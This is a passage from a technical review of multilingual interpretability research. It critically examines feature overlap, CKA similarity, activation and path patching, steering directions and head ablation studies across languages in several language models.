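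The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over all layers. The last column converts it into the share of each set that also appears in the other, 2J / (1 + J), assuming the sets are the same size.

| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
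| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The overlap between the English sentences and the Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Each text had about 22 active features, so a pair shared roughly 16 at the peak, compared with an average of about 5 for unrelated sentences. Karne found the same pattern in smaller Gemma models and in a Llama model with different autoencoders, although the Llama scores were lower overall.

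Changing only the script replaces about a sixth of the active features, so a moderate difference between two languages can arise without any difference in grammar or meaning. Cyrillic text also splits into more tokens (an average of 45 per sentence, compared with 39.5 in Latin script), but this explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

Karne then tested whether individual features keep their meaning. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic label described content, such as "political leaders". A feature that tracks political leaders should also respond to the Serbian translation. At layer 53, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. At layer 16, the failure rates for the two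 scripts were almost equal, at 20.8% and 21.3%. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms that were rare in training, as Serbian Cyrillic probably was.

Some of these failures may be due to inaccurate labels rather than the features themselves. In a manual check of 60 misses, Karne judged that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the texts that most activated the feature, but that only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The label gives no reason to expect the feature to be active on any of them. A different feature may also have been active instead in Serbian Cyrillic. The study did not test whether any of the features affect what the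 model writes.

### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers can also compare activations directly, without an autoencoder. A popular score for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Suppose a researcher records p neurons on n English sentences in a table X, with one row per sentence, and on the n Spanish translations in a table Y. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

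CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. Take the dot product of every English sentence with every English sentence, including itself, do the same in Spanish, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is high if sentences that resemble each other in English also resemble each other in Spanish.

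Two languages can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if they encode the same information in different neurons. Suppose that in English, neuron 1 is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and neuron 2 is +1 for past tense and −1 for present. In Spanish, the two neurons swap roles. With one sentence for each of the four combinations of number and tense, all the dot products between sentences are the same in both languages, so CKA is 1. But a later neuron that gets number from neuron 1 in English would get tense from it in Spanish.

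Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be unaffected by such swaps, or by any other rotation, because the order of neurons is arbitrary in separately trained networks. In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) object that this is the wrong choice within one multilingual model, where neuron 1 is the same neuron in every language. They propose correlating each neuron with itself across translations and averaging the correlations, which would give 0 in this example.

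CKA can also be high for networks that do different things. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained to classify small photographs with one trained to memorise random labels for the same photographs and with an untrained one. The classifier's early layers had relatively high CKA with those of the other two, although the three networks' early layers responded to drastically different visual patterns, which were not equally useful for classification.

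Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%, whether they made all the layers look alike or different. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, at 85.5% accuracy. These manipulations were deliberate, and the researchers say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. But the results show that a high or low CKA score alone isn't enough to determine how a network behaves.

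Another weakness is that CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests CKA by deleting directions from the last layer of BERT one by one, starting with those of least variance. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of them were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that used the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. If a model stores grammatical number along a low-variance direction, CKA could miss a large difference between languages in how it does so.

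Low CKA scores can also be misleading. Del and Fishel trained three models on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian that differed only in how they rescale activations. In one of them, CKA between languages dropped to nearly zero in the second half of the layers. Yet after further training on an English reasoning task, this model scored 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian, about the same as the other two. In the same layers, more than half of the English sentences were closer to their own French translation than to any of the other 9,999 French sentences. A few extreme values may cause such low scores, since Davari and colleagues proved that moving a single data point far enough can bring CKA close to zero.

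### What a similarity score needs

A score needs a baseline from unrelated content, because chance can produce high values. If X and Y are independent random numbers for 300 sentences and 4,096 neurons, linear CKA is about 4,096 / (4,096 + 300), or 0.93. With so many neurons, two random vectors are almost at right angles, so each sentence has a large dot product only with itself in both tables, and the two lists of dot products nearly match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes corrected versions, one of which leaves out each sentence's product with itself. A simple check is to shuffle the translations so that each English sentence is paired with the wrong Spanish one, then recompute the score.

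Shuffling does not control for similarity already present in the input. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two image networks with randomised weights, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it adapted to new images. Images that look alike produce similar activations even in a random network. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the similarity between the images themselves, the scores were 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. Translations also share features such as names, numbers and length before a model processes them, so an untrained copy of the model, like the one Chi and colleagues used, is a second useful baseline.

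Feature counts need a similar correction. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes autoencoders for a model that covers more than 70 languages. A first analysis classified 941 features as specific to one language, and 752 of them were Irish. But an average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English, so Irish dominated the activation counts of many features that were not specific to it. Giving each language equal weight reduced the number of language-specific features to 226, 93 of them Irish. About 76% of all features were active across many languages and scripts.

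Even with a good baseline, a score does not show that the shared activity affects the output. In 30 Thai answers from the same model, the activity of Thai features had almost no correlation with quality (0.05). The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship, but the features were fully active even when the model described Thailand's former capital as an Indian actress. A score can also predict performance without the shared activity causing it. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that a comparison of neurons tracks multilingual performance and transfer between languages better than CKA does, but more training data in a language could improve both the score and the performance. Experiments are also needed to determine whether a high CKA means that two languages can exchange activations.

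To test whether shared features matter for subject-verb agreement, a researcher could remove the features that are active on both "The keys to the cabinet" and "Las llaves del armario" and measure how far the logit differences for "are" and "son" fall. The researcher should then remove equally active features that the two sentences do not share. If the logit differences fall as much, the overlap does not show which features matter for agreement.

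## Swapping activations between matched sentences: studies of grammar

Grammar suits activation patching because changing one word in a sentence can change which verb form should come next. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", which take "has" and "have" respectively. Each patch works as in the example with "keys" and "key", but a full experiment needs many pairs. Researchers usually keep a pair only if its tokens line up and the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. They then patch every component in turn and average its effect over the pairs.

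Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the model and working down to small ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà first patched the whole residual stream, one token and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the stream at the subject noun had a large effect on the verb. Around layer 13, the information reached the last token. They then patched each attention layer and feed-forward layer, and finally each head at the last token.

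### Path patching

Ordinary patching does not show how a component's effect reaches the output, because every later component can react to the new value. A head might copy the subject's number to a later neuron, which then makes "have" more likely. Or the head might promote "have" itself, while the neuron only strengthens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching the head gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes the two cases by letting the new value reach only one chosen target.

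Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to study GPT-2 Small. To test whether head A directly influences head B, a researcher can:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, saving every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence with A's output set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that B would now receive.
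3. Run the original sentence again, changing only B's input. Let everything after B react as usual, and measure the logit difference.

The feed-forward layers recompute in step 2, so "directly" here means "without passing through another head". If the target is the final logits, step 3 is unnecessary. Researchers usually start with the logits, find the heads that affect them directly, and then look for the heads that affect those heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths, so researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on one set of paths and no others.

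### Agreement neurons in five languages

An important precursor to this work looked at single neurons. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated English agreement prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one:

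y = p(observe) / p(observes)

They then gave one neuron the value it takes on "The doctors near the cars", left the rest of the prompt's processing alone, and computed

effect = y_after / y_before − 1

averaged over prompts. If the swap raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5.

For each language, Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects. Two random lists of 30 from multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons would share at least one neuron only 8.6% of the time. In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, the overlap between languages was significantly above chance for every construction, though most of the neurons were still specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was mostly no greater than chance. In both models, however, the effects rose and fell across the layers in much the same way in each language, so comparing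 layers would have made multilingual BERT's agreement mechanism look far more shared than comparing neurons does.

The low overlap may exaggerate the difference between languages. Mueller and colleagues also replaced long English words such as "managers" and "observe" with short ones such as "cats" and "see". If the top neurons handled agreement regardless of vocabulary, they should have been nearly the same for both sets of words. The overlap was significant but smaller than that, so some of the mismatch between English and French may come from the particular words used. The method also required single-token subjects and verbs, which restricted the study to languages with a lot of training data. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) later extended the search for agreement units to 57 languages.

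### A number signal in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a more specific mechanism in Gemma 2B. At the last token, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the English verb. This head attends broadly to the context, so its attention pattern would not have revealed its importance. Head 4 in layer 17 had a smaller effect, although it focuses on the subject noun, as one might expect of an agreement head.

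The output of head 7 varies mostly along one direction, which separates sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. Neuron 2069 in the same layer appears to respond to this signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights and got negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. The neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. This is good evidence that the neuron can respond to the head's signal, although path patching from the head to the neuron would have tested the connection more directly.

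The Spanish pairs were sentences like "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" (the engineer or engineers who helped the singer). They differ in more words than the English pairs because the article, noun and first verb all change with the subject's number, so the model could get the number from any of the three. Patching still identified the same two heads, and a third head made the correct verb less likely in both languages.

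The later stages were less alike. The feed-forward layer in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons becomes active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs, such as French "ont" and Italian "avevano", in several languages other than English. The model therefore seems to use the same number signal in both languages, but partly different neurons to produce the matching verb.

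To test whether the signal is interchangeable, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the number direction in 50 English examples and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model then preferred plural verbs. Subtracting the direction when the subject was plural made the model prefer singular verbs. In one example, the ten most likely next tokens included "era", "es" and "fue" (was, is and was) before the change, and "son" and "eran" (are and were) after it. Most of the other tokens stayed on the list, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

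This shows that the English direction is sufficient to change the number of the Spanish verb in this model. It doesn't show how much the model normally depends on the head, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't remove it. The vector they added was also as long as the head's entire output, so the change may have been larger than any that ordinary sentences produce.

### Finding the right name in English and Chinese

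Zhang and colleagues studied a task that doesn't depend on word endings. In "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small does this, and found a circuit of 26 heads. The main types are:

| Type of head | Role in the Susan-and-Mary sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Susan", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
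| Previous token heads | Copy "Susan" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Induction heads | At the second "Susan", attend to that word and also signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, use these signals to turn the name movers' attention away from "Susan" |
| Name mover heads | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" but make the name less likely |

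The circuit also includes backup heads for the name movers. To identify the name movers, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's fixed matrices, rather than relying on attention, and checked whether the same name came out among the five most likely tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Zhang and colleagues translated the task into Chinese and gave both versions to BLOOM-560M, which preferred the right name in 100% of English sentences and 95% of Chinese ones. Head use had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between the English task and an English past-tense task. These correlations are evidence of structural similarity only, because the method measures how much a head adds to the residual stream without changing anything in the model. Some overlap between unrelated tasks is to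 be expected, since *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had already reported that different English tasks can reuse the same components.

The causal evidence comes from path patching. Zhang and colleagues ran it separately in English and Chinese and found mostly the same heads in the same roles.

Two separately trained models, GPT-2 Small in English and CPM in Chinese, solve this task by similar steps. Both contain duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads. When Zhang and colleagues removed an S-inhibition head from CPM, the name movers began to promote both names, as expected from the English circuit. One clear difference is that GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a head that makes the repeated name less likely.

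Because Zhang and colleagues looked for head types already known from English, they could have missed a mechanism that exists only in Chinese. Two models with no weights in common also learned similar steps, so similar steps alone do not show that BLOOM has one circuit for both languages. The stronger evidence for a shared circuit is that the same heads in BLOOM carry out these steps in both languages.

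### A past tense that only English marks

English and Chinese differ more on the task of putting a verb in the past tense. After the English prompt "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", the model should produce "visited". In Chinese, the verb has the same form in both sentences, so the model only has to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that handles Chinese better than BLOOM does, on 62 verbs.

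They set the output of the late feed-forward layers to zero. In English, the share of cases in which the model preferred the past form to the present fell from 97.44% to 47.44%, about what one would get by guessing. There is no equivalent figure for Chinese because there is no second verb form to compare. The available comparison is how often the right verb was the model's top prediction:

| | Before removal | After removal |
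|---|---|---|
| English | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese | 25.08% | 24.19% |

This is strong evidence that the late layers are needed for the English past tense. The Chinese result rests on much less data. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report that the model initially got 25.81% of the Chinese verbs right, or 16 of 62, and its 24.19% without the late layers is 15 of 62. The test therefore shows only that the model can still get those few verbs right without the late layers.

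The task also differs between the languages here, since the English model has to add an ending and the Chinese model has to repeat a word. An English control that repeats the verb, such as "Now I visit. Today I also visit", would show whether the late layers matter for English in general or only for adding the ending. It seems more likely that they matter only for the ending, given how little the Chinese predictions changed.

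#### The highest-ranked heads

Patching showed that attention heads 4 and 5 in layer 19 influenced the final logits more than any other heads. But when Zhang and colleagues set both to zero, the rank of the correct English verb hardly changed. Instead, the present-tense verb rose by an average of 83 places, and present-tense forms became the second most likely prediction.

The heads seem to work mainly by suppressing the wrong form. Suppose the logits are as follows:

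| | "visited" | "visit" | Logit difference | Rank of "visited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads in place | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Both heads removed | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The logit difference, the usual score in path patching, falls by 5. The rank stays the same because "visited" is still ahead of every other token. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can change because only the wrong answer's logit changed, and that a rank doesn't reflect changes too small to cross a threshold. They recommend checking the logit of each answer separately.

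The replacement values may widen the gap further. Path patching inserts values from a present-tense sentence, which may add support for "visit", while zeros only remove the heads' support for the past tense.

Zhang and colleagues describe these heads as crucial for the English task, but the ablation supports only the weaker claim that they maintain a large gap between the two verb forms. The model can do without them, judging by the rank it gives the correct verb. They are not needed in Chinese either, where removing them moved the correct verb up by about five places on average. However, the researchers could run path patching only in English, because Chinese has no minimal pairs for tense, so their ranking of the heads cannot show which ones matter most in Chinese.

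Three heads in layer 21 behaved more like shared components. They promote the verb, its other forms and related words. In English, removing them lowered the right verb by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking; in Chinese, it lowered verbs by 202 places. The model thus appears to choose the verb with the same heads in both languages and then, in English, use late feed-forward layers to put it in the past tense.

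### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues tested whether the sharing of circuits between languages depends on what the grammar requires. Their prompts followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into 29 languages. The clean and corrupted versions had different pronouns, such as "he" and "I". In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the pronoun in the tested contrasts. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it does not, and in English it changes only in the third person singular. The researchers patched one attention head at a time in six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

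They scored each head in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit L of the right token:

M_target = average of (L_patched − L_corrupted)

Minimal-pair recovery is the share of the gap in the average logit difference, Δ, that the patch recovers:

M_pair = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose Δ is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. A head that raises both verb forms by 2 has a target-logit recovery of 2 but a minimal-pair recovery of 0. A head that raises the right form by 1 and lowers the wrong one by 1 has a target-logit recovery of 1 and a minimal-pair recovery of 1/3, because it restores 2 of the 6 points of difference. Minimal-pair recovery therefore measures only the choice of ending. Target-logit recovery also rises when a head makes every form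 of the verb more likely, but it works in languages where the verb has only one form.

Among languages that inflect the verb, the heads' minimal-pair scores had an average correlation of 0.59. The average was lowest for switching from "they" to "we" (0.50) and highest for switching from "I" to singular "you" (0.69). Target-logit scores were less similar and varied more, but they were still much more alike between two inflecting languages than between an inflecting language and a non-inflecting one.

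In all six models, English scores were more similar to those of inflecting languages in the third person singular, where "speak" becomes "speaks", than when the verb stays the same. The difference was largest in Gemma and BLOOM and small in Mistral and Llama 2. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuits when languages require the same grammatical operation. This explains the English result better than a fixed division between English and other languages would.

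But noise could produce part of this pattern. When the right token is "speak" in both prompts, patching has little to restore, so the scores may be mostly small, irregular changes. Two sets of such scores will not correlate well, even if the model processes both languages the same way. Noise could also explain why similarity was low among the non-inflecting languages themselves, three of which are closely related.

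A simple check would be to split the 50 prompts for each language in half and correlate the two sets of scores. This would also help interpret the average of 0.59, because if half the variance in each language's scores were noise, two languages with exactly the same circuit would have an expected correlation of only 0.5.

The overall pattern held in every model family, and neither model size nor accuracy explained it. Further training to follow instructions didn't change it consistently. In BLOOM-1B7, similarity between languages tended to increase during training, so the shared circuit seems to develop gradually.

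The prompts are a more serious limitation, as Gidi and colleagues acknowledge. A model may handle a request to conjugate a verb differently from agreement in an ordinary sentence. The pronoun also comes immediately before the verb, and Mueller and colleagues found different patterns of effects depending on whether other words separate the subject from the verb. These heads may therefore not be the ones that matter in a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet".

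### Do the shared heads attend alike?

Gidi and colleagues also argue that the shared heads serve the same function in each language. They took the heads that ranked among the 20 highest-scoring in both languages and measured how much attention each head gave to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. These attention profiles had an average similarity of 0.928 for minimal-pair recovery and 0.926 for target-logit recovery.

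These numbers are less impressive than they look. The comparison includes only heads on both lists, so it excludes any head that matters in only one language, where we would most expect a difference. The three categories are also very broad. The table gives the average attention of the top 20 heads, and the infinitive's share is calculated from the other two.

| Languages and score | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
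|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting, minimal-pair | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Inflecting, target-logit | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-inflecting, target-logit | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

Gidi and colleagues say the attention profiles clearly separate inflecting from non-inflecting languages. They do not name the similarity measure they used for the shared heads. If it was cosine similarity, the two target-logit averages in the table would score

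(0.291 × 0.177 + 0.024 × 0.061 + 0.685 × 0.762) / (0.745 × 0.785) ≈ 0.98

So two profiles that they call clearly different would be more similar than the average pair of shared heads. The Pearson correlation is similar, at 0.97. Even a head that ignored the pronoun and the infinitive would have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the average for inflecting languages, because "everything else" dominates the calculation.

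This comparison is imperfect because averages over many heads vary less than individual heads do. The measure may also not be cosine. If it were the amount of attention two profiles share, the averages for inflecting and non-inflecting languages would score 0.89, and 0.93 would be slightly more informative. With either measure, unless there is a baseline, such as the similarity between randomly chosen heads on the same prompts, the number adds little to the patching results, which remain the better evidence that the languages share heads.

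### One direction for many languages

Gidi and colleagues compared where patching works in each language but did not test whether languages encode grammar in the same form. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this for 15 languages and four models, including Tiny Aya and two small Llama models. They studied number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and sentences such as "I know what she saw", in which the object has moved from its usual place.

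Instead of replacing a whole activation, they changed it along one direction a. If b is the activation on one sentence of a pair and s is the activation on the other, the new value is

b + ((s − b) · a) a

where a has length 1. Everything at right angles to a stays as it was. Boguraev and colleagues trained a on pairs in one language until the swap changed the model's prediction. They then used the same direction on pairs in another language. For example, a direction trained on "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" might also switch Italian "è" to "sono".

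The directions worked across languages in all four models and for all three constructions. Training can sometimes find a direction that changes the output without reflecting anything the model normally uses, so the researchers included controls. In one, they kept "The man" and "The men" but measured the effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". In another, they applied a direction trained for one construction to the other two. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control.

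Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar syntax, for every construction and at every position tested. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Boguraev and colleagues found no overall effect of model size, although they had expected smaller models to share more because they have fewer parameters. For the two kinds of agreement, differences in syntax mattered slightly more in larger models. The results complement those of Gidi and colleagues by showing that sharing is a matter of degree and depends on how similar the grammars are.

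This kind of swap can't show whether plural lies at the same end of a direction in both languages. Replacing a with −a leaves the formula unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so a direction could work in both English and Italian even if plural lay at the positive end in one and the negative end in the other. A neuron that uses the direction to detect number in English would then give the wrong result in Italian. The steering experiment in Gemma 2B rules this out only for English and Spanish in that model, where adding the English plural direction made Spanish verbs plural rather than singular.

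## Removing heads and neurons and measuring the damage in each language

Patching can show that a component changes the verb without showing that the model normally depends on it. To test that, researchers remove components and score the model on each language separately. The results vary greatly with how they choose the components, how many they remove and what they compare the damage with.

### One head at a time in English and Hindi

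The simplest design removes heads one at a time. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, did this for every head in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Aya-23-8B, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages. After each removal, he gave the model 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi, then used GPT-3.5 to check whether its answers matched the correct ones.

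Naufil sorted the nearly 400 heads into four groups: those that affect only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither. He lists 31 English-only heads and just 12 that affect neither language, so removing almost any head changed at least one of the two scores.

Noise could produce all four groups. Removing an irrelevant head still slightly alters everything computed after it, which can change answers that were close to a tie. Suppose removing such a head changes 10 of the 500 answers in each language, and each change is equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The number of right answers stays the same only if five changes go each way, which happens about 25% of the time. The head would then appear to affect both languages 57% of the time, only English 19%, only Hindi 19% and neither 6%.

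Naufil's examples suggest that many answers were close to a tie. One question was about which substances are more dangerous to be exposed to. The answer, according to the passage, is insoluble uranium compounds, but removing any one of eight heads, in seven different layers, changed the model's answer to soluble compounds. On a question about a treaty that Canada refused to agree to in 1923, the full model answered incorrectly, and removing any one of five heads corrected the answer. One of those five is head 1 in layer 21, which Naufil classes as specific to Hindi, although the question was in English.

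The study has no random control or significance test. Comparing single heads with random single heads would not help much, since the study tested every head in these layers. A better check would be to classify the heads using half of the questions and see whether they fall into the same groups on the other half.

### Language-general and language-specific heads

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, removed groups of heads instead, and chose them with an importance score. Imagine a gate m that multiplies a head's output, set to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The most direct score for a language would be

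importance = average over texts of [L(m = 0) − L(m = 1)]

Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads, so this would take 1,024 extra runs through the texts for every language. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the slope g of the loss at m = 1, which a single forward and backward pass gives for all heads at once. If the loss changed in a straight line, turning the head off would raise it by −g. They count only the texts on which weakening the head makes predictions worse:

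score = average over texts of (|m · g| if g < 0, otherwise 0)

This score includes the benefit of a head on texts where it helps but ignores the harm it does on others. If g is −0.2 on half of the texts and +0.2 on the other half, removing the head should leave the average loss about the same, but its score is 0.1. The score can also miss redundant heads. When two heads supply the same information and either is enough, the slope is close to zero for both, even if removing both would greatly increase the loss.

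Liu and colleagues computed the scores on Wikipedia text, using ten languages each for Aya and Llama-3.2-3B and seven for Mistral-7B. A small minority of heads, mostly in the lower layers, had much higher scores than the rest.

#### Heads with high scores in every language

A head counted as language-general if it ranked in the top 4% of heads in Aya, or the top 19% in Llama, for every language. About 1% of Aya's heads and 5% of Llama's qualified. Random selections of the same size would have almost no heads in common across so many languages, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The 1% and 5% aren't comparable, because Llama's cutoff included a much larger share of its heads.

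Liu and colleagues then disabled these heads while the models summarised 500 news articles per language. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of a summary with those of a reference summary. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

| Language | Aya, random | Aya, general | Llama, random | Llama, general |
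|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +0.2 | −9.2 | +2.1 | −5.2 |
| Vietnamese | −1.5 | −10.3 | +4.1 | −32.7 |
| Indonesian | −1.3 | −20.4 | −2.8 | −19.6 |
| Korean | +0.2 | −15.6 | +0.7 | −23.1 |
| Hindi | +0.8 | −1.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Spanish | −2.8 | −11.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Chinese | −0.6 | −17.1 | not tested | not tested |
| English | not tested | not tested | −1.4 | −8.2 |
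| Japanese | not tested | not tested | +2.0 | −10.8 |
| Thai | not tested | not tested | −1.1 | −17.3 |
| Average | −0.8 | −12.3 | +0.5 | −16.7 |

(Liu and colleagues put the average loss for Llama at 19.2 points, but their scores for the individual languages give 16.7.)

These heads matter more than random ones, but not equally in every language. Removing them from Aya lowered Hindi performance by only 1.7 points, even though the importance score ranked them among the top 4% of heads for Hindi. Other heads may have compensated, or predicting Hindi Wikipedia text may depend on these heads more than summarising Hindi news does.

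The control is also weaker than it could be. Liu and colleagues say only that they removed the same number of random heads. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the lower layers, so removing them disturbs the input to nearly all the later layers. Many random heads will be in later layers, where removal affects fewer layers. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), a study of heads involved in translation, avoids this problem by drawing its random heads from the same layers as the targeted ones.

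Without the general heads, the models sometimes wrote repetitive or meaningless text. This suggests that the heads support coherent writing in general, a much broader role than serving as a shared mechanism for something like grammatical agreement.

#### Heads with high scores in one language

Liu and colleagues selected language-specific heads by taking the top 2% for each language and excluding the general ones. They measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

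In all three models, disabling a language's heads raised perplexity on that language more than disabling random heads did, and this held for every language. In Aya, disabling the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.94. In Llama, disabling the Indonesian heads raised perplexity on Indonesian text from 2.98 to 6.47, while disabling random heads raised it to 3.00. But the scores used to choose the heads estimate the effect on loss over Wikipedia text, and perplexity on Wikipedia is the same loss in another form, so the result mainly confirms that the quick estimate works.

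A more informative test disabled one language's heads and measured perplexity in every language. Perplexity in almost every language rose most when that language's own heads were disabled, so the heads are at least partly specific. English had the smallest proportional rise from disabling its own heads in all three models, at 17% in Aya, 20% in Llama and 13% in Mistral. Indonesian perplexity in Llama rose by 117%. The models may have more backup for English, since it usually makes up a large part of the training data, or English may rely more on the heads that Liu and colleagues set aside as general.

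Language-specific heads also influence which text a model uses. Liu and colleagues gave models two conflicting descriptions of someone's job, such as "scientist" in Chinese and "teacher" in Hindi, and asked in English what the job was. The models tended to follow the second description, which was closer to the question. When the researchers strengthened the heads for the first language or disabled those for the second, the models followed the first description about 10 percentage points more often.

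In another experiment, they trained only the gates of each language's top 2% of heads, 14 to 20 numbers per model, on 200 questions. Accuracy on 800 other questions rose by about 5 points on average, 4 points more than when they trained the same number of randomly chosen gates. This time the set included the general heads, so the gain is not evidence about the language-specific heads alone.

### Choosing heads by attention and removing them

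Liu and colleagues chose heads by their estimated effect on the loss, so their results cannot show whether heads with similar attention patterns are equally necessary. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target-Language Generation via Retrieval-Transition Heads* by choosing heads based on their attention and then removing them.

They studied retrieval heads, which attend to a piece of text while the model copies it. They hid a sentence in a long stretch of Wikipedia text and asked a question that could be answered only from that sentence. One hidden sentence says that the best thing to do in Beijing is to walk in Chaoyang Park and have an espresso in the evening. A head's retrieval score is the share of copied tokens for which it gave its largest attention weight to the hidden sentence. Each language had 600 tests, but they were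 built from only three hidden sentences, placed at different positions in texts of different lengths. The translations were automatic and did not always match. For example, the English has a misprint about being unable to "dive a car", which the Swahili translation repeats and the German corrects to "drive".

In Qwen2.5-7B, 200 of the 784 heads were retrieval heads in at least one of English, German, Chinese and Swahili, and 118 of these were retrieval heads in all four, an overlap of 59%. Random sets of the same average size would have only about one head in common. The overlap was 50% in Llama-3.1-8B and 44.5% in Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. Across five languages, it was 57.4% in Qwen and 41.5% in Phi. Adding a language cannot increase the overlap, because it cannot add heads to the common set or remove any from the total.

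Phi also had the largest share of retrieval heads found only in English, at 21.8%, compared with 10.2% in Llama and 6.0% in Qwen. Patel and colleagues attribute this to Phi's mostly English training data and smaller size. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

To test whether the heads with the highest retrieval scores are necessary, they masked the top 15, 25 or 50, or the same number of random heads. The table shows Llama's accuracy on school-level maths problems, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

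| Heads masked | English | Chinese | German | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| 15 random | 72.4% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 28.4% | 54.2% |
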